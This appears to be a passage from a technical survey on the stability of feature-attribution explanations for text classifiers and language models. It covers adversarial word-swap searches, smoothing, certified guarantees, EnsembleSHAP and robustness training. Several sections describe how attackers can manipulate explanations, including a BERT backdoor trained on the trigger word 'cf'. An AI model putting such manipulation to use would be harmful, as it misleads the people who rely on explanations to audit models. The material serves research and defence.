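The similarity measure can matter as much as the attribution method. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* gives an example in which a search changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's report of heartburn. The similarity between the LIME explanations before and after these changes was 0.90 with a Jaccard index that accounts for LIME's scores, 0.75 with rank-biased overlap at $p = 0.5$, and 0.50 with Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each word has moved.

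The researchers ran the same kind of search with nine measures, each time trying to bring the similarity down to a threshold. The table shows the share of texts on which they reached 50%, before and after they gave partial credit for synonyms:

| Measure | Short sentences, before | Short sentences, after | Symptoms, before | Symptoms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.88 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
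| Spearman's footrule | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0 |
| "Kendall" | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$ | 0.07 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

Nearly all the apparent successes with the Jaccard index and Spearman's footrule disappeared. Suppose a search replaces one of the top five words with a perfect synonym that takes the same rank. The top-five lists before and after the replacement share four of six distinct words, so the Jaccard index is 0.67, even though the explanation is essentially the same. Giving the synonym full credit raises the index to 0.83, which is still below 1 because the formula counts both words in the denominator.

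The correction may go too far in other cases, because the researchers measured synonymy with word embeddings, which give even unrelated words some similarity. They also applied the correction only after the search had finished. A search that aimed to lower the corrected measure might have succeeded more often.

They conclude that Kendall's measure is too sensitive to be useful, but their formula counts the positions at which two lists have different words, while the usual Kendall correlation counts the pairs of words that change order. If the last of ten words moves to the top, all ten positions change, but only nine of the 45 pairs change order, so the usual correlation is still 0.6.

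The search method also affects the estimate. Burger and Walter compared the usual greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps ten altered versions of a text, discards the worse half, and makes new versions by combining the survivors and changing more words. With rank-biased overlap at $p = 0.5$, the genetic algorithm lowered the similarity to 30% for 45% of the symptom descriptions, while the greedy search did so for 9% of them. For short sentences, the figures were 24% and 15%.

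These results come from only about 20 texts per setting. The genetic algorithm also took about 250% longer, and if it explained more versions, it would have found more low similarities by chance alone. Still, the results show that a failed greedy search is poor evidence that an explanation is stable.

Burger and Walter suggest finding the fewest word changes needed to bring the similarity below a threshold, since a method that fails after one change is worse than one that fails after five. In one case, changing "play" to "toy" in "while i play tennis" moved "tennis" from seventh place to first and lowered the similarity to 29%. But "while i toy tennis" is ungrammatical, so the count is meaningful only if someone has checked the changed texts.

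### Evidence from ordinary rewording

Users often phrase the same request in different ways, usually without adversarial intent. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) replaced words in film reviews with dictionary synonyms, each with a probability of 20%, and used SHAP to explain the predictions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The paper's Explanation Stability Score fell for every model and dataset. For BERT on short reviews, the drop from 0.110 to 0.095 was statistically significant.

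The stability score, however, is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of different reviews with the same label, so it never compares a review with its own paraphrase. If rewording reversed the sign of every SHAP score, each explanation would become its opposite, but the stability score wouldn't change. The study shows that synonym swaps make explanations of different reviews slightly less alike, but not how much they change the explanation of any one review.

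A September 2026 study compares each text with its own paraphrase. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) trained a model called MTAG-Probe to identify which parts of a conversation led a chatbot to give an unsafe response. To create the training labels, they replaced one of the user's turns with a neutral question, let the chatbot answer again, and checked whether another model rated the new responses as less unsafe.

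They then paraphrased every user turn in the test conversations and left the chatbot's replies unchanged. MTAG-Probe's F1 score for finding the right turns fell from 61.9 to 46.9. The scores it gave the turns before and after paraphrasing had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.419. Its F1 score for finding the right words fell only from 91.4 to 88.0, which Subramanian and colleagues interpret as a sign that it remains fairly reliable within a turn.

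That second result is hard to interpret. In a related comparison on the same test set, 82.4% of the scored characters belonged to the evidence. At that rate, highlighting everything would give an F1 score of about 90, so a score of 88 doesn't show much skill at finding the right words.

The drop for turns is more informative, but errors by MTAG-Probe may not explain all of it. Subramanian and colleagues kept the original labels and didn't generate new chatbot responses to the paraphrased turns. A paraphrased turn might no longer have caused the unsafe response, in which case a faithful explanation should no longer attribute the response to it. MTAG-Probe is also a trained predictor, so we can't infer from its sensitivity to wording how sensitive Integrated Gradients or occlusion would be.

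### A test procedure for generated text

The objections above suggest a procedure that separates noise, changes in the model and errors in the attribution method. An example case is the prompt "The meeting was on Monday, but Priya moved it to Thursday. When is the meeting?" with the response "Thursday".

1. Fix the response and the target score. Let the model answer the original prompt once, and keep that response $y$ for the whole test. The target score of any prompt $x$ is the log-probability of this response, $s(x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. To compute it, the model reads the fixed response instead of writing a new one. Only words in the prompt receive scores. Subramanian and colleagues used nearly this setup to apply Integrated Gradients to unsafe responses, with the average log-probability per token.

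2. Measure the noise floor. Explain the original prompt at least ten times with different random samples and record how similar the explanations are. Gradient methods without random sampling should give the same scores each time, but small numerical differences can arise when software processes prompts in different batches. Subramanian and colleagues used settings that prevent this in their replacement experiments, and discarded any run that failed to reproduce the original conversation exactly.

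3. Make three sets of changed prompts. The first contains random synonym swaps and harmless formatting edits. The second contains natural paraphrases, such as "Priya rescheduled the meeting from Monday to Thursday. When is the meeting?" The third comes from an adversarial search. The random swaps should use the same synonym list and the same number of changes as the search, so that any difference between the two is due to the searching.

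4. Confirm that the meaning and the output are the same. A person should read at least a sample of the changed prompts. The model should then answer each one afresh, always choosing the most likely token, and the log-probability of the fixed response should stay within a limit chosen in advance. A limit of 0.1 allows the response's probability to change by about 10%.

5. Align the words. Add up the scores of the tokens in each word, then match each word or phrase with its counterpart. In the example, "moved it" corresponds to "rescheduled", while "but" has no counterpart. Report how much of the total score falls on unmatched words. If it is a large share, compare whole sentences instead.

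6. Run several methods that work differently, such as occlusion, Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP, with the same target score. Compare each method with its own noise floor. If LIME's similarity falls from 0.82 on unchanged text to 0.78, the change in wording accounts for only 0.04. A fall from 1.00 to 0.85 for Integrated Gradients is larger, although 0.85 is the higher number.

7. Repeat the faithfulness test on the changed prompt. Delete the words that each explanation ranked highest, from both the original and the changed prompt, and compare the effects with those of deleting random words.

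The output check in step 4 will probably exclude many prompts. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 language models on factual and mathematical questions and found substantial inconsistency between equivalent wordings, even when the models always chose the most likely token. Average accuracy can hide this inconsistency. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words changed around 50 answers for each model tested on a set of science questions but had almost no effect on accuracy, because the swaps corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. The analyst therefore has to check every prompt and should report how many failed, since the prompts that pass are those where the model is least sensitive to changes in wording.

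A model will rarely reproduce a long response word for word. The analyst can instead check whether the new response makes the same claims, and can still explain the original wording if its log-probability has stayed close to its earlier value.

The amount of computation depends mostly on the attribution method. For a 200-token prompt with 20 random changes and 20 paraphrases, occlusion needs about 8,000 runs of the model, while AttnLRP needs about 40 backward passes. The adversarial search adds several hundred more explanations.

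### Interpreting the results

Suppose that the explanation of the original prompt ranks "moved" second, after "Thursday", and the explanation of the paraphrase ranks "Priya" second. The analyst deletes each of these words from both prompts and records how much the log-probability of "Thursday" falls. Some invented figures show two possible outcomes:

| Prompt | Without "moved" or "rescheduled" | Without "Priya" |
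|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Paraphrase, if the model's route changed | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Paraphrase, if only the explanation changed | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In the second row, the new explanation correctly describes a change in the model. In the third, the model still depends on the same words, and the new explanation is wrong. Combining this test with a comparison across methods gives the following patterns:

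| Explanations | Effects of deletion | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| No method changes beyond its noise floor | stay the same | The explanations are stable for these changes, but may all be wrong |
| All methods change in the same way | change to match | The model now uses different parts of the prompt |
| All methods change in the same way | stay the same | The methods share an error |
| Only one method changes | stay the same | That method is unstable on this prompt |
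| Only one method changes | change to match | The other methods missed a change in the model |

When all methods change together and they work differently, a reasonable first guess is that how the model reaches its output has changed. But saliency, SmoothGrad and gradient times input might all change together because they use the same gradient. The deletion test distinguishes a change in the model from an error the methods share.

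If only one method's explanation changes, the analyst should first check whether the search targeted that method. A text optimized against Integrated Gradients will usually affect Integrated Gradients most, which doesn't show that occlusion is more stable. To compare the methods fairly, the analyst can run a separate search against each one with the same number of attempts, or use only the random changes and paraphrases, which don't target any method.

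One method's explanation can also change while the others stay the same because that method measures something different. When a small change makes the smaller input of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ the larger one, saliency switches completely from one input to the other, while the Shapley values barely move. Both are right, because saliency measures the slopes, which have changed, and Shapley values measure the average effect of removing each input, which has barely changed. To test saliency here, the analyst should change each input very slightly, rather than delete it, and check whether the output responds as the slopes predict.

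The three sets of changes also indicate whom an unstable explanation affects. If natural paraphrases move an explanation well beyond the noise floor, ordinary users will get different explanations for the same request, and no single one is a general account of the model. If only the adversarial search moves it that far, the explanation may be adequate for debugging but unsafe where someone benefits from manipulating it, as in content moderation. If random swaps move the explanation as much as the search does, either the search was weak or the explanation is so fragile that an attacker could change it without a search.

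## Making attributions more stable

If small rewordings change an explanation too much, a developer can change either the attribution method or the model. Changing the method doesn't affect the model's answers, but the new scores may be less faithful. Retraining the model, or taking a vote among its answers to many versions of the input, can make it easier to explain, but the explanations then describe a different model, which may be less accurate.

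### Averaging over altered inputs

Smoothing replaces the explanation of one input with an average over nearby inputs $z$, where the kernel $k(x,z)$ sets the weight of each:

$$A_k(x) = \int A(z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, saliency gives scores of 1 and 0 at the point (1, 0.99), but 0 and 1 at (0.99, 1). SmoothGrad with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives 0.53 and 0.47 at the first point, and 0.47 and 0.53 at the second. The scores now barely change between the points, although their ranking still reverses.

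Averaging over noisy copies loses detail. At (1, 0.8), small changes to $x_2$ have no effect on the output, but SmoothGrad gives $x_2$ a score of 0.08 because it is the larger input in 8% of the noisy copies. More noise makes the scores more stable but also more alike. Similarly, if the altered copies of the text "not good" include some without "not", the average mixes two opposite effects of "good".

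Smoothing doesn't always make an explanation less faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that smoothing lowers sensitivity and, under certain assumptions, infidelity. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) combines sampling with a statistical test and evaluates the method on images and text. The method slightly lowered some explanations' scores on ordinary tests of faithfulness but raised them on the paper's own robust versions of those tests. The paper suggests that unsmoothed explanations overfit to fragile features, but a faithful explanation should show those features if the model relies on them.

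SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 gradient computations per explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues propose a faster alternative in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), which replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve and needs only one backward pass. On images, both techniques made explanations much harder to manipulate. Rieger and Hansen object in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) that the faster technique defeats the purpose of an explanation because it explains a different network from the one that made the prediction.

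Smoothing may also add little robustness to a model already trained to keep its explanations stable. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) reports attacks aimed directly at smoothed explanations of small photographs. For such models, smoothed and unsmoothed explanations were about equally robust.

### A guarantee about predictions

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, use random masks to prove a form of stability. In their work, an explanation is a set of selected features, and it is stable if showing the model more features doesn't change the predicted class. They start with any classifier $h$, keep each feature with probability $\lambda$, set the rest to zero, and average the class probabilities over many such masks $s$:

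$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[h(x \odot s)\big] \qquad \text{with } \Pr(s_i = 1) = \lambda$$

Hiding or revealing one feature affects only the masks that keep it, which are a share $\lambda$ of the total. Each class probability can therefore change by at most $\lambda$ per feature, and the gap between the top two classes, $p_A - p_B$, by at most $2\lambda$. The predicted class stays the same for up to $r$ changes, where

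$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1/8$ and probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, $r$ is 3.4, so the guarantee covers three features.

The guarantee has two forms. When the model is given only the selected features, adding up to $r$ others won't change its prediction. Removing up to $r$ unselected features from the full input won't change the prediction either. The value of $r$ differs between the two cases because the model's probabilities differ.

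Neither form guarantees that an attribution method will give similar scores to a reworded text. The guarantee for removals provides no evidence that the explanation is good, because its $r$ depends only on the model's probabilities for the full input, so a random selection of features would get the same $r$. For additions, the selection affects $r$ only through the model's confidence when given those features alone, so the analyst has to check separately that the model predicts the same class from them as from the full input.

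A smaller $\lambda$ gives a stronger guarantee but hides more of the input. At $\lambda = 1/8$, the classifier receives only an eighth of the features at a time. Xue and colleagues tested two image classifiers and a RoBERTa model that classified the sentiment of tweets. Accuracy fell as $\lambda$ decreased, but less for the two transformers than for the older image network. The proven values of $r$ seem conservative, since attacks on 250 photographs often failed to change the prediction even when they could alter up to half the features.

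### Reusing the votes of an ensemble

*EnsembleSHAP*, which Yanting Wang and Jinyuan Jia released in March 2026, explains a classifier that already works by voting. This kind of classifier, known as the random subspace method, is a defence against attacks on a model's answers. For a text of $d$ words, the procedure is:

1. Draw many random subsets of $k$ words, and mask all the other words in each case.
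2. Have an ordinary classifier $h$ label each masked text. The label with the most votes, $\hat y$, is the ensemble's answer.
3. For each word, find the share of the subsets containing it that voted for $\hat y$, and divide this share by $d$.

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\big(h(z) = \hat y \mid i \in z\big)$$

Suppose the text is "a tedious, overlong film", each subset $z$ has two words, and the classifier votes "negative" whenever it sees "tedious" or "overlong". It then votes "negative" on five of the six pairs. "Tedious" and "overlong" each score 0.25, while "a" and "film" each score 0.17. The scores add up to 0.83, the share of votes for "negative". However, "a" and "film" score two-thirds as much as the other two words just for appearing alongside them, so the scores are useful mainly for ranking. Wang and Jia prove that the ranking matches that of Shapley values for the vote share.

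Because the votes already exist, an explanation adds only about 0.03 seconds. Running LIME on the whole ensemble could take a million classifier runs, since the classifier would run on 1,000 subsets of each of 1,000 altered texts.

The guarantee concerns an attacker who replaces up to $T$ words and changes the ensemble's answer. If $M$ is the set of replaced words and $E(x')$ contains the $e$ highest-ranked words in the explanation of the new answer, then for every such altered text $x'$,

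$$|M \cap E(x')| \ge r$$

At least $r$ of the replaced words must appear among the top $e$. The proof relies on an attacker being able to change a subset's vote only by replacing a word in it. If "negative" leads by 80% to 20%, the attacker has to change the votes of 30% of the subsets. If each subset contains a fifth of the words, any one word appears in only 20% of the subsets, so replacing one word isn't enough. Each vote for the new answer also raises the scores of the replaced words in that subset, which makes it harder to keep them out of the top $e$.

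This doesn't protect against searches such as TextExplanationFooler, which keep the answer the same. Computing $r$ also requires the votes for the original text, so someone who has only the altered text can't do it. Because the votes come from a random sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, 99% in the experiments.

One step of the proof implies a weaker limit on how much answer-preserving changes can affect word scores. In a 40-word text with eight words per subset, a replaced word appears in 18% of the subsets that contain any other given word. Replacing it can therefore change the other word's score by at most 18% of the maximum. Words with similar scores could still swap places in the ranking.

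Wang and Jia tested the method on 200 texts from each of three datasets, using a BERT classifier that saw 20% of the words at a time. For the backdoor attack, they trained the classifier to respond to the meaningless word "cf" and then inserted it three times into each text. For the adversarial attack, they replaced words with synonyms until the answer changed. The table shows how often deleting the highest-ranked 20% of words changed the ensemble's answer:

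| Texts | Method | Film sentences | Film reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Shapley values | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Clean | EnsembleSHAP | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Backdoor | Shapley values | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Backdoor | EnsembleSHAP | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial | Shapley values | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Adversarial | EnsembleSHAP | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The comparison favours EnsembleSHAP because Wang and Jia computed the Shapley values for the single BERT classifier and then tested them on the ensemble. It shows that an explanation of one model may not suit another, but not that the new formula is better. In a further test on clean texts, ContextCite also explained only the single classifier, yet it matched EnsembleSHAP on film sentences (0.68 for both) and came close on news (0.38 compared with 0.42).

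EnsembleSHAP ranked 93% to 100% of the inserted backdoor words among its top ten. It found 84% of the adversarial synonyms in film sentences, 29% in film reviews and 53% in news, while Shapley values found 86%, 24% and 52%. The film reviews had about 14 replaced words on average, so a list of ten often couldn't include them all. Many of the synonyms were easy to spot because the researchers had switched off the check for similarity in meaning. In one news article, "Chicago Board Options Exchange" became "boodle gameboard alternative Exchange".

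### Training the model for stability

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer on inputs altered to mislead it. If $L$ is the usual training loss, $y$ the correct answer and $\delta$ a small change to the embeddings, the model minimizes

$$L(x, y) + \lambda \max_{\delta} L(x + \delta, y)$$

This stabilizes the explanation only indirectly, by making the output less sensitive to small changes. Attribution regularization targets the explanation itself by penalizing its largest change over nearby inputs $x'$:

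$$L(x, y) + \lambda \max_{x'} d\big(A(x), A(x')\big)$$

*DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) applies both adversarial training and attribution regularization to models of medical text, including drug reviews and hospital discharge summaries. It reports that both made explanations harder to change, and that attribution regularization was more effective. In one review, a patient who took Zoloft "didn't feel much better or happier". For a normally trained model, the explanations before and after changing "happier" to "anything" had a cosine similarity of −0.32, so many of the scores changed sign. After adversarial training, a similar swap gave −0.05. After attribution regularization, the attack lowered the similarity only to 0.79, by changing "sexual dysfunction" to "nerve dysfunction". That is a different side effect, so even a faithful explanation might have changed.

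It is less clear whether such training makes explanations better. Alongside AttInGrad, Edin and colleagues tested three kinds of robustness training on their medical-coding model. One was adversarial training with altered embeddings. Another penalized large gradients of the loss. The third, token masking, trained the model to give nearly the same output with about 90% of the tokens masked. The table shows how well the explanations matched the evidence that human annotators had marked (F1 score, %):

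| Training | Attention | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 41.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 37.7 | 33.0 | 33.1 | 41.2 |
| Token masking | 37.0 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 41.9 |
| Adversarial training | 35.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 39.3 |

Adversarial training slightly lowered the score for every method. The other two techniques mostly raised it, but by 1.5 points at most, which is no more than the typical variation between training runs for most of these methods. Edin and colleagues conclude that robust models give more plausible explanations, which is a generous reading of such small differences. They acknowledge they can't tell whether the gains came from the model ignoring irrelevant words. The scores measure plausibility, so they don't show whether the explanations became harder to attack. Sinha and colleagues attacked an adversarially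 trained BERT model and found that its explanations were still fragile.

### How much of the instability is real

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that the usual measures exaggerate how fragile explanations of images are. If every important pixel moves one place to the left, the heat map looks the same, but the overlap between the top pixels may be close to zero. They propose counting a pixel as a match if it lies within a few pixels of one of the original top pixels. The table compares the two measures on ImageNet, using a network with normal or adversarial training and random changes to the pictures:

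| Method | Normal, exact match | Adversarial, exact match | Normal, within 3 pixels | Adversarial, within 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Kamath and colleagues conclude that adversarial training stabilizes explanations on small datasets but not on large ones. The exact-match results fit this conclusion for saliency and Integrated Gradients, but not for DeepLIFT, which became much more stable.

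The objection to exact matching is reasonable, but the new measure may be too lenient. The comparison used the top 1,000 pixels from each attribution, and a pixel counted as a match if the other set had one anywhere in the 49-pixel square around it. In a standard 224-by-224 image, two random sets of 1,000 pixels would score about 0.62. The chance level is lower when the top pixels are close together, but a score of 0.71 is still much less impressive than it looks.

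A similar measure for text could still give an attribution credit for stability when its top score moves from "ships" to "the" in the phrase "the ships". This would be risky for a phrase like "not good", because the neighbouring words have very different effects.

### Using several methods as protection

Word swaps that distort one method's attributions transfer only partly to other methods, so averaging the attributions from several methods might protect against an attack aimed at one of them. However, an attacker who knows which methods a company uses can target them together.

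Rieger and Hansen tested this directly on 100 photographs. They averaged saliency, LRP and guided backpropagation, a variant of saliency that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The attacker knew the model, the methods and their weights in the average. In one attack, the goal was to make the explanation resemble that of a different photograph. In another, it was to remove all importance from a square in the middle of the picture:

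| Explanation attacked | Rise in correlation with the other photograph's explanation | Importance left in the square |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.74 | 6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 2% |
| LRP | 0.81 | 1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 4% |
| Average of three methods | 0.54 | 14% |

The average was harder to manipulate than any single method, but both attacks still changed it substantially. The second attack removed 86% of the importance from the square. The paper's abstract describes the network as robust, but its appendix states that the average is "not completely robust".

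The attacks also weren't equally strong. In the first experiment, the attack on the averaged attribution changed the pictures less than half as much as any other attack. Rieger and Hansen interpret this as further evidence that averaging removes weaknesses. But the attack may have stopped too early, in which case a longer search could have done more damage. A fairer test would allow the same amount of change to the pictures for every method.

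A search like TextExplanationFooler could target the average in the same way for text, since the search needs only a list of scores for each candidate. The attacker would have to run every method on each candidate, so averaging three methods that take equally long would triple the attack's computing time. A developer can also design a model to make explanations of it misleading, and tests that change only the inputs can't rule this out.

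### Reporting stability together with faithfulness

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that minimizing sensitivity alone leads to a constant explanation. A gain in stability therefore means little without a measure of faithfulness. Less extreme versions of this problem are harder to notice. For example, if a developer averages every explanation with the same fixed list of scores, the distance between any two explanations halves, but the explanations contain no new information about the model.

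*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats stability and faithfulness as competing goals. It chooses the explanations of many inputs together, because the stability of one explanation depends on those of its neighbours. For example, at the two points where saliency's scores for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ are swapped, a developer could minimize the squared distance of each explanation from the true gradient, plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance between the two explanations. With $\lambda = 0$, saliency's scores stay unchanged. With $\lambda = 1$, they become 0.67 and 0.33 at the first point, and 0.33 and 0.67 at the second. As $\lambda$ grows, all four scores approach 0.5, where the explanations no longer show which input determines the output.
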